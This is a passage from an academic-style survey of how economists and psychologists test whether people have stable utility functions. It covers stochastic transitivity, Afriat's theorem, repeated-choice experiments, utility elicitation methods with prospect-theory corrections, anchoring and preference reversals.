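Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which is that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular, because a person's ranking may change from one moment to the next. Each member of the committee described earlier had a consistent ranking of three cars, but the committee's majority votes ran in a circle. A person who adopted each member's ranking a third of the time would choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Their choices would form a circle on average, even though their ranking was consistent at every moment.

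Some patterns of choice, however, don't fit any mixture of transitive rankings. A transitive ranking satisfies at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The person in the example is at that limit. Someone who made each of these choices 80% of the time would have a total of 2.4, which no mixture could produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's results, to results from more than 20 other studies and to a new experiment of their own. Mixtures of transitive rankings fitted most of the data.

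Michael Birnbaum objected, in a comment on the paper, that the test uses only how often each option in a pair is chosen and ignores which choices were made together. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the person passes the test even though their preferences are always circular.

Even if Regenwetter and his colleagues are right, they have defended only transitivity, not the weak claim, which requires a stable ranking. Someone who drifts between three rankings has a utility function at every moment but no single function throughout the experiment. In the random utility model with fixed utilities, the person does have a single function throughout, but that model can't produce the circle on average.

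### Choices from budgets

Researchers can also test for a single ranking without repeating a question, by changing prices and observing what people buy. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread. On Monday, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket cost $10 on the day it was bought but would have cost only $8 on the other day, so on both days the shopper passed up the cheaper basket. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can explain both purchases.

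Afriat's theorem covers any finite number of purchases. It states that some utility function that rises with quantity fits them exactly when they contain no loop like this one, however long. To construct the function, one looks for a utility U for each basket and a positive number λ for each day, which acts as the value of an extra dollar that day. For any two baskets x and y, they must satisfy

U(y) ≤ U(x) + λ(x) × (cost of y − cost of x),

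with both costs at the prices on the day the shopper bought x. In the example, the two inequalities are U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 2λ(Monday) and U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible for positive numbers. Afriat proved that when there are no loops, numbers that satisfy all the inequalities always exist.

Almost everyone makes some mistakes over a long series of purchases, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. To calculate the critical cost efficiency index, they shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, each rejected basket cost $8 out of a $10 budget. The contradiction disappears once the budgets fall below $8, so the index is 0.8. If Monday's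 basket is the better one, the shopper wasted $2 on Tuesday by paying $10 for a worse basket when the better one cost $8.

A high score means little if a shopper choosing at random would also get one. In the example, a contradiction arises only if the shopper picks, on both days, a basket that was also affordable on the other day. Those baskets make up a third of each day's budget line, so someone who picked a random point on each line would contradict themselves only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time and would otherwise look perfectly rational. More budgets make the test much harder to pass, since 25 budgets contain 300 pairs that could conflict.

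Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide money between two assets under 25 different budgets in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Only one asset would pay out, and each had an equal chance. The average score was 0.88, so the typical subject's choices became consistent once the budgets shrank by about 12%. Simulated subjects who chose at random scored far lower. Scores varied widely between people, and those with higher scores tended to live in wealthier households, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. This suggests that the scores reflected more than luck in the experiment.

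Beating random choice is still a low standard. A subject can score exactly 1 by following a simple habit, such as always buying equal amounts of both assets or always spending everything on the cheaper one. The index also tests only the weak claim that choices fit some utility function. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measured how far subjects' choices in three large experiments departed from expected utility, and found many subjects whose choices fitted some utility function but not an expected utility function.

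### Seventy-five decisions without feedback

Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the two approaches by repeating the same questions and checking whether the answers were consistent across different sets of options. They recruited students in St Andrews and Bonn and analysed the choices of 308 of them. The students chose from 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries and saw every menu five times. Prizes ranged from nothing to 24 pounds or euros. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 75 decisions at random and played the chosen lottery for real money. Until then, the students did not see any lottery played or learn anything new about the options. They could also put off a choice for a small expected cost.

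The first 15 decisions and the last 15 presented the same menus in the same order, so the two rounds are directly comparable.

| Share of the 308 subjects in Dohmen and Gerasimou | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit one ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| At most one decision away from a ranking | 56% | 78.5% |
| Violate transitivity | 25% | 12% |
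| Violate independence | 32% | 25% |

The top two shares each rose by about two-thirds. Luck can't account for results this good, because simulated subjects who chose at random rarely came within one decision of fitting a ranking. Subjects' average time per decision also fell from 21 seconds to 8.

These figures treat each round separately. To test whether one ranking fitted all 75 decisions, Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for ties. They counted two lotteries as equally good for someone who took one three times and the other twice from the same menu. Philosopher Donald Davidson and economist Jacob Marschak had warned in 1959 that such a rule could explain almost any inconsistency as indifference, but the ties have to agree across menus. A subject who treats A1 and A2 as equally good when choosing between them can't always take A1 when a menu offers both alongside other lotteries. Someone who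 chose at random would have less than a 1% chance of passing as indifferent between all the lotteries, because they would have to pick every lottery in every menu at least once in five tries.

With ties allowed, a single ranking fitted all the choices of 26% of subjects. Expected utility fitted 17%, or 22% counting only two-option menus. Without ties, the shares fall to 11% and 10%. So if the ties are genuine, many apparent contradictions came from people who didn't mind which lottery they got. Standard random utility models don't allow for this. Duffy and Smith (2024) point out in *The random thickness of indifference* that in those models two options' utilities, including the random term, are equal with probability zero, so the smallest change in utility is enough to break a tie.

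Five repetitions are too few to separate ties from noise, though. Dohmen and Gerasimou also checked five conditions that random utility models imply, and 66 subjects met all of them. Of these, 65 were also among the 80 whose choices fitted a single ranking with ties.

Their data offer little support for circular preferences. Weak stochastic transitivity held for 90% of subjects, and nobody consistently preferred one lottery to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Only half the subjects met a stricter condition, which requires a person who usually prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C at least as often as A over B and B over C. Fixed utilities with the same noise for every pair would satisfy this condition, because the utility differences add up. If d/s is 1 for A against B and for B against C, it is 2 for A against C, and the person chooses A over C 88% of the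 time. But with five answers per pair, a person who fits the model perfectly will often fail the condition by chance.

The results give only limited support to expected utility. The experiment tested independence with only one pair of menus, in which the second menu halved the chances of winning in the first. A subject who tossed a coin in both would pass half the time, so a failure rate of 25% in the last round isn't especially low. The lotteries also left out guaranteed prizes, which is where Allais found his violations. The results therefore support the weak claim more than the strong one, and only for some of the subjects, since 42.5% did not fit a ranking without ties even in the last round.

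### Whether practice reveals preferences or creates them

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to explain this kind of improvement in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but need experience, and a reason to pay attention, before they can act on them. If so, inconsistent early choices measure those preferences poorly, and experimenters should rely on later ones.

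Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects fit this account fairly well. They received no new information about the lotteries, so any improvement must have come from thinking about the choices or getting used to the task. At the end, the experimenters returned to pairs in which a subject had chosen differently in the first and last rounds and asked which lottery the subject preferred now, without revealing which choice had come first. Subjects named the later choice in 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%. If they had been choosing at random throughout, the two figures would have been about equal.

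An older experiment shows a similar improvement. Knowles describes how Becker, DeGroot and Marschak asked two students for certainty equivalents of even gambles. As Stauffer and his colleagues later did with monkeys, they used the gambles to find the sum with a utility of 0.5 and then the sums with utilities of 0.75 and 0.25. An even gamble between the last two sums should be worth the same as the first. The students usually valued it differently, but the average discrepancy shrank over three sessions.

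Other studies of practice disagree. Dohmen and Gerasimou report that Hey found no sign of improvement in 2001, when 53 people answered the same 100 questions in five sessions. In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, subjects moved towards expected utility if they saw the outcome of each gamble, but not if they could only think about their choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt did find improvement from thought alone in 2015, with 54 subjects. Dohmen and Gerasimou's result is more reliable because their sample is about six times as large as any of these, but sample size doesn't explain why the other results differ.

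Practice might also create consistency by giving people time to settle on a rule. For example, someone might always choose the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, and break ties by choosing the larger middle prize. In 13 of Dohmen and Gerasimou's 15 menus, only one lottery has the smallest chance of paying nothing, so no tie-break is needed. This person would pass all of their tests and count as a perfect expected utility maximiser. Yet someone following the same rule would choose a certain penny over a 99% chance of £1,000, and hardly anyone would prefer the penny. A subject who discovers the rule halfway through the experiment becomes faster and more consistent, and will probably stand by the later choices when asked. Of the 53 subjects whose choices fitted expected utility throughout, 52 were averse to risk, as someone following this rule would appear to be.

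The subjects who became consistent also scored slightly higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who never did, 0.63 against 0.58. This doesn't show whether they found their preferences or found a rule, because cleverer people may be better at either. Dohmen and Gerasimou leave open whether their subjects discovered or constructed their preferences. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, they replaced "learned" with "converged" to describe how subjects came to maximise utility.

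If practice only removes noise, it should make people's choices more consistent without shifting them in a particular direction. Some evidence suggests that it does shift them. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) divides 22 rounds of risky budget choices into halves. The average efficiency index rose from 0.967 to 0.981, but subjects' underlying preferences also differed between the halves, which made their choices over all 22 rounds less consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, mention an experiment with feedback in which subjects became more neutral towards risk as they gained experience, and another in which more than half changed their choice between the first decision and the last. Plott could reply that the early choices contained systematic errors as well as noise. If so, nobody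 can tell from consistency alone when the errors have stopped.

A better test is to give people different starting points and see whether they end up with the same values. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec did something close to this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They played people an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Next they asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, but the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. Each group seemed to have a stable preference, but the amounts it demanded depended on a number the experimenters had chosen. An unpleasant noise has no familiar price, though, and people may be harder to sway about groceries,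 which they have bought hundreds of times.

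## Asking for the same number in different ways

Repeating a question shows how much a person's answers vary, but it can't reveal an error that the person makes every time. To look for such errors, researchers estimate the same utility using several kinds of questions. If the person has a utility function and the researchers use the right rule to interpret the answers, the estimates should be about the same.

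### The main methods

To find a certainty equivalent, the interviewer varies a guaranteed sum until the person considers it as good as a fixed gamble, such as a coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. If £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, the certainty equivalent has utility 0.5.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes two ways to find further points on a utility function. The interviewer can change the chance, since a sum that is as good as a 25% chance of £100 has utility 0.25. Or they can halve the interval with a second coin toss, between nothing and the sum already found, as Becker, DeGroot and Marschak did with their students. For someone who follows expected utility, both methods must give the same sum.

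A probability equivalent question, such as the one about Bangkok or the standard gamble in health research, fixes the sure outcome. The respondent states what chance of the gamble's better result would make the gamble as attractive as the sure outcome, and that chance serves as the sure outcome's utility.

Time trade-offs, which health researchers also use, leave out risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. If the answer is seven, the condition has a utility of 0.7, provided every year of life counts equally. If the value of a life is proportional to the square root of its length, the same answer implies a utility of √0.7, or 0.84. And since the question involves no gamble, it isn't obvious that the answer belongs in an expected utility calculation. Wakker and Deneffe raise that objection to direct scaling, in which people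 rate outcomes from 0 to 100. Even someone who follows expected utility could rate outcomes in the right order but with the wrong gaps between them.

Wakker and Deneffe designed their own trade-off method so that it wouldn't matter how people treat probabilities. Suppose one gamble pays £100 on heads and £20 on tails, and another pays £x on heads and £10 on tails. The interviewer raises x until the person is indifferent, say at £120. The extra £20 on heads then makes up exactly for the missing £10 on tails. Next, the first gamble pays £120 on heads and £20 on tails, and the person now wants £145 on heads to accept £10 on tails. If h and t are the weights this person gives to heads and tails, the two answers imply

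h × [u(120) − u(100)] = t × [u(20) − u(10)]

h × [u(145) − u(120)] = t × [u(20) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from £100 to £120 is worth as much to this person as the step from £120 to £145. Further questions extend the scale in equal steps of utility.

The interviewer never needs to know the weights h and t, which only have to stay the same from one question to the next. They could be 0.5 each or distorted, and the interviewer could even replace the coin with an event with no known probability, such as whether an operation succeeds. But the interviewer has to ask more questions about more complicated gambles, and an error in the first answer carries over into all the later ones. The method also needs an outcome that comes in small steps, such as money or years of life.

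### How far the answers disagree

A researcher can sometimes estimate a person's utility function even when their answers disagree slightly. Eliashberg and Hauser (1985), in *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference*, give the example of a householder who compares a solar heating system that saves a known amount with an oil system that saves $1,200 a year in good conditions and $200 in bad ones. For each of nine solar savings, the householder states the chance of good conditions that would make the two systems equally attractive. If the utility of saving x dollars is ((x − 200)/1,000) to the power r, each answer gives a value for r. An answer of 65% for a $600 solar saving gives 0.47, and 30% for $300 gives 0.52. All nine values lie between 0.46 and 0.56. Eliashberg and Hauser treat them as random draws around one true value, which a researcher can recover if the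 errors average out to zero or if their bias is known.

Many studies have found errors that don't average out. According to Eliashberg and Hauser, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker reported in 1982 that people's apparent attitude to risk may depend on whether a question involves only losses or both gains and losses, and on whether its wording is abstract or concrete. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) lists later findings. Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that probability equivalents give systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents, and McCord and de Neufville found in 1986 that the utility function from certainty equivalents depends on the probability in the gambles.

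In a 2005 health study by Pinto-Prades and Abellan-Perpiñan, the utility of a single condition ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure used to measure it. If a cure costs $10,000 for each year of full health, as in the earlier example, each unit of utility gained would cost about $19,000 at the lower figure and $50,000 at the higher one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods on the same 65 economics students in Murcia. The students used a different method in each of five sessions, held at least a week apart, and had to explain their answer to a practice question before they started. The researchers found every point of indifference through a series of choices, since earlier work suggested people are less consistent when they name a figure outright. One of the two health conditions involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety.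 The table gives the median answers for 38 years with this condition and the utilities they imply if every year of life counts equally. In all the gambles, the alternative to survival is death.

| Method | What the students supplied | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalent | The chance of 38 healthy years that is as good as 38 years with the condition | 72% | 0.72 |
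| Certainty equivalent | The number of years with the condition that is as good as that gamble | 42 years | 0.72 × 38/42 = 0.65 |
| Value equivalent | The number of healthy years the gamble must offer to be as good as 38 years with the condition | 46 years | 0.72 × 46/38 = 0.87 |
| Probability lottery equivalent | The chance of 38 healthy years that is as good as a 35% chance of 38 years with the condition | 17% | 0.17/0.35 = 0.49 |
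| Value lottery equivalent | The number of healthy years, at a 35% chance, that is as good as a 35% chance of 38 years with the condition | 18 years | 18/38 = 0.47 |

Each student's own probability equivalent set the chance in the next two questions, so anyone following expected utility should have answered 38 years to both. Instead the utilities ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. The methods came out in much the same order for both conditions and for periods of 13, 24 and 38 years, whereas random error would have made the answers scatter. The three methods that compare a gamble with a sure outcome gave higher utilities than the two that compare one gamble with another. Those two didn't differ significantly from each other, which fits other evidence that people depart from expected utility mainly when one of the options is certain.

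### How the wrong rule produces two numbers

People who follow prospect theory would produce contradictions like these even if they made no mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It departs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They are loss averse, so a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. And they replace each stated probability p by a weight w(p). For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula is

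w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the median value of γ among their subjects was 0.61. With that value, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, a 25% chance 0.29, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71. People treat small chances as larger than they are, and medium and large ones as smaller.

Suppose someone weights probabilities in this way, and their utility rises in a straight line from 0 at £0 to 1 at £100, so that £25 has utility 0.25. An interviewer who assumes expected utility tries to find the sum with utility 0.25 by halving. An even chance of £100 is worth 0.42 × £100 = £42 to this person, and an even chance of £42 is worth 0.42 × £42, or about £18, so the interviewer records that £18 has utility 0.25. As a check, the interviewer then asks about a 25% chance of £100, which is worth £29 to this person, and records that £29 has utility 0.25.

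According to these notes, the person is indifferent between £18 and £29, which is absurd. Yet both answers were sincere, and the person would give them again every time. Neither method gives the right shape for the utility curve, either. If the interviewer also looks for the amount with utility 0.75, halving gives £66 and a single 75% gamble gives £57. The points from halving lie on a curve that gets steadily flatter, which suggests someone who is risk-averse at every level of money. The curve from single gambles is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

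The conflict disappears if the interviewer uses the right weights. The £18 came from two even gambles, so its utility is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18. The £29 came from one 25% gamble, so its utility is 0.29. Both points now lie on the straight line.

Probability weighting alone can't explain why probability equivalents exceed certainty equivalents. If £50 is as good to someone as a 65% chance of £100, it shouldn't matter whether the interviewer fixes the £50 and asks for the chance, or fixes the chance and asks for the sum. Loss aversion can explain the difference if people take their reference point from whatever the question holds fixed. When the £50 is fixed, people may think of it as already theirs, so the gamble could gain them another £50 or lose them the £50 they have. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the person in the example would want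 a 79% chance of £100 before giving up the £50. When the gamble is fixed, the person may start from nothing and so have nothing to lose. The same person would then say that £60 is as good as a 79% chance of £100. An interviewer who assumes expected utility would therefore give both £50 and £60 a utility of 0.79.

### Corrections to real answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, developed corrections of this kind for probability and certainty equivalents and tested them on people's actual answers. The corrections removed the systematic disagreement between the utilities from the two methods. They used Tversky and Kahneman's published values for weighting and loss aversion, which came from other people's choices, so nobody had adjusted the values to make these answers agree. The result is good evidence for the "another rule" reading, at least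 for these two methods.

The same corrections had mixed success with the five methods in Murcia. If we apply Tversky and Kahneman's values to the median answers in the table, the probability equivalent falls from 0.72 to 0.44, the certainty equivalent from 0.65 to 0.50 and the value equivalent from 0.87 to 0.53. The value lottery equivalent stays at 0.47, because both its gambles have a 35% chance and the weights cancel. These four methods, which had ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, now agree to within 0.1. But the probability lottery equivalent rises from 0.49 to 0.70, because the correction assumes that the students treated a 17% chance as 24%. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that these students exaggerated small chances less than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did.

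Two conditions, three durations and ten pairs of methods gave 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, 44 of them showed a significant difference. Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced this to 33, and values fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted four parameters to reconcile five utilities. The fitted values also changed with the question. For the condition in the table, the weighting parameter for gains was 0.93 for the question about 13 years and 0.73 for the one about 38, although the length of a life shouldn't affect how someone treats a probability.

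Some of the remaining disagreement contradicts prospect theory. The probability and value equivalents hold the same outcome fixed, so the theory predicts that the students would answer 38 years to the value question, but they answered 46. In an earlier version of the study, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) suggest that people pay more attention to whatever they have to adjust, which in this question is years of life. They also tested rank-dependent utility, a theory of disappointment aversion and two theories in which a sure outcome has a special value. None of the theories explained all the answers, but prospect theory came closest.

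The trade-off method avoids the need for a correction. Wakker and Deneffe tried it in two experiments, one about money and one about length of life, and also asked for certainty and probability equivalents. People were more averse to risk when the stakes were years of life. Under expected utility, this would mean their utility function was more sharply curved for years than for money. But the trade-off method found similar curves for both, so Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake. *Equal Tails* (2015) proposes a smaller change to the classical methods, giving all the gambles in a comparison the same range of outcomes. In its first experiment, this made the utility function from certainty equivalents less curved.

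### Programs that assume a rule

A designer of decision software has to choose a rule before asking the first question, and can ask only a few. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, note that answers become less reliable as the number of questions grows.

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) presents a method that allows for inconsistent answers. It uses a random utility model, in which the person follows expected utility but makes random errors, and finds the utility function and typical error size that together make the observed choices most likely. The utility function can take any shape that rises with money and never gets steeper, so the model assumes the person is never attracted to risk. Chen and Liu prove that the estimate approaches the true function as answers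 accumulate, if the questions are suitable and the person follows expected utility with errors of the kind the model assumes. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker who met these conditions.

A person who weights probabilities doesn't meet the program's assumptions. The person in the earlier example values a 10% chance of £100 at nearly £19 and would take it over a sure £15. Under expected utility, that choice implies a utility below 0.1 for £15. But no curve of the permitted shape goes below 0.15 at £15, so the program must treat the choice as an error. If the person makes the same choice ten times, the program records ten errors and classifies the person as careless.

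Other programs keep every utility function that fits the answers so far and remove candidates with each new answer. This can remove the person's actual function if the program assumes the wrong rule, even though it seems safer than picking one best guess. If the same person is offered £45 for certain or an even chance of £100, they take the £45, because the chance is worth only £42 to them. A program that assumes expected utility concludes that £45 has a utility above 0.5 and removes every function that disagrees, including the person's actual one, a straight line that gives £45 a utility of 0.45. Further questions will narrow the set around a wrong function or leave it empty, in which case the designer can at least tell that something is wrong.

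Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, reduce this danger by making the rule part of what the program must find. Each candidate combines a utility function with two weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses. The program chooses each question so that either answer removes many candidates, then calculates how much cash an investor needs to hold under the worst remaining candidate. The straight line with Tversky and Kahneman's weights would remain a candidate after the question about £45. So far, Zhang and colleagues have tried the method only on artificial answers, and a person who doesn't follow prospect theory could still fit none of the candidates.

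### Four rankings of the same lotteries

The contradictions so far arise when a researcher uses the wrong rule to turn answers into utilities. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) found contradictions that don't depend on such a rule. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with the same average payout. In one pair, the safer lottery offered a 20% chance of $3 and the riskier one offered a 2% chance of $30. In another, the safer lottery offered a 20% chance of $27 and the riskier one offered an 18% chance of $30.

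The subjects valued each lottery in four ways. In two of them, they said how large a prize would have to be for a 20% or 50% chance of winning it to be as good as the lottery. In the other two, they said what chance of winning $30 or $40 would be as good as the lottery. The table shows which lottery most subjects valued more highly.

| Subjects gave the value as | Low-chance pairs, such as $3 at 20% or $30 at 2% | High-chance pairs, such as $27 at 20% or $30 at 18% |
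|---|---|---|
| A sum at a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A sum at a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of $40 | Safer | Safer |

Each way of asking gives a different ranking. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory can explain this, because someone who prefers the 2% chance of $30 to the 20% chance of $3 should name both a larger sum and a larger chance of $30 for it, as long as they like more money and better odds. Wherever two formats gave opposite results overall, at least half of the subjects contradicted themselves, most of them in the same direction as the group. So if the subjects had stable preferences, their errors can't be the kind that average out.

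Shubatt and Yang assume that they did, and attribute the errors to the difficulty of the comparisons. A subject asked which sum at a 20% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $3 can easily answer $3. The question is much harder for a 2% chance of $30, because a 20% chance of any sum between nothing and $30 offers better odds but a smaller prize. An unsure subject gives an answer somewhere in that range, which is usually too high because the lottery is worth so little. When subjects are asked instead which chance of $30 is as good as each lottery, the 2% chance of $30 becomes the easy one to value, and they overvalue the 20% chance of $3. In the model, the same mechanism produces some of the patterns that economists attribute to probability weighting, even in people who follow expected utility.

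If this is right, we can learn little about what someone wants from the size of a valuation, but we can learn something from the difference between two valuations if the comparisons were equally hard. That would rule out the common practice of estimating a person's risk aversion from certainty equivalents. But the experiment doesn't establish that the subjects had stable preferences, because the results would look the same if they had no settled ranking of these lotteries until the format of the question supplied one. Shubatt and Yang's model has the advantage of predicting which way the answers will move.

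### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Anchoring is harder to dismiss as bad measurement, because a number that has nothing to do with the options changes the answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec chose that number themselves in the experiment with unpleasant noises, but in another experiment from *Coherent Arbitrariness* it came from the students' social security numbers. Students wrote down the last two digits as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for various goods, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest digits offered $16.

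The students still priced the goods in a sensible order. Almost all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. A researcher who saw only one student's answers would have no reason to suspect that the digits had influenced the prices.

The weak claim holds for the goods but is doubtful once money is among the options. If a student would buy the keyboard at $30 after writing down 85, but refuse it at $30 after writing down 12, no single ranking of the keyboard and the $30 fits both choices. There is also no obvious way to correct for the anchor. A researcher can correct for probability weighting by asking other questions to learn how the person treats probabilities. Correcting for an anchor requires knowing the price the person would have given without one, but people who see no anchor may rely on some other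 number that happens to be in their minds. Averaging over many anchors doesn't help either, because the average depends on which anchors the researcher chose.

A defender of fixed preferences can say that the students had definite values for the keyboard and that the anchors pulled their answers away from those values. If so, the pull should be weaker when people know the options well or can work out what they are worth. Later experiments give this some support. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with noises and also found a weaker effect than the original. Anchoring therefore seems to be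 weaker evidence against utilities for money gambles than the first results suggested. But in the standard gamble, people answer questions about illnesses most of them have never had, and they may have little more basis for their answers than the students had for valuing the keyboard.

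## When choices and stated values disagree

If people's choices and stated values both came from one stable ranking, people would choose the option they say they value more. Around 1970, psychologists found that people often choose one option but state a higher value for the other, a pattern they call preference reversal.

### The original bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of winning, and a $ bet, with a large prize. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The $ bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

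In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay to play each bet.

Fourteen more students took part one at a time and played for real money, making every decision three times. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter used a method devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. After a student named a selling price, a roulette wheel set a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise he played it. Under these rules, a student does best to name the price he thinks the bet is worth. If he thinks it is worth 400 points but asks for 500, he will miss a counteroffer of 450,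 and if he asks for 300, he may have to sell for 350.

| Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Stated a higher price for the P bet | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Reversals after choosing the P bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Reversals after choosing the $ bet | 6% | 27% | 11% |

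Carelessness would explain some reversals, but it's harder to see why it would produce so many more in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the P bet, and that people report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the P bet in both tasks, d the share that favour the $ bet in both, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out, which leaves

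p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p × (1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave figures above 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. A $ bet needs a much larger adjustment than a P bet. In the first experiment, students priced $ bets an average of $3.56 above their expected value and P bets an average of 7 cents below. The second experiment provided better evidence. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, and the losses had no such effect on their prices.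 The relative size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices. Random error would not be expected to produce this pattern.

Fixed probability weights don't explain the reversals either. Someone who treats a 33% chance as 40% should do so both when choosing and when pricing, and so should choose the bet they price higher.

A reversal can also cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a P bet over a $ bet three times. Each time he priced the P bet at 400 points, but he priced the $ bet at 500, then 650, then 550. If he is willing to trade on these answers, an experimenter can sell him the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The experimenter then has both bets back and 150 of the student's points. Of eleven students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three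 changed one only after hearing about this kind of trade, and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed an answer may have recognised a mistake, or they may have given in to an interviewer whose comments became steadily more directive.

Economists suspected that better experiments would eliminate the reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They used six pairs of bets much like the originals and let people say that they were indifferent. They paid one group according to its decisions and gave another a fixed fee. To keep early winnings from affecting later answers, they paid for only one decision, picked at random at the end. After choosing the P bet, people in the fixed-fee group reversed 56% of the time, and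 people paid according to their decisions reversed 70% of the time. After choosing the $ bet, both groups reversed between 10% and 13% of the time.

Stakes alone therefore don't remove reversals, and neither does gambling experience. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. Repeated trading may reduce them. Collins and James (2015) mention that James Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996 by having people price the bets repeatedly in a market. That result fits Plott's view that people discover their preferences through practice.

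### Constructed preferences or a biased procedure

Some economists looked for an explanation in which people still rank their options. Naming a price amounts to choosing a gamble that ends in either keeping the bet or selling it, so the roulette wheel rewards honest prices only if people obey the independence axiom. Someone with preferences like those Allais described might therefore ask for more than the bet is worth to them. Others suggested that reversals come from circular preferences, such as preferring the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet.

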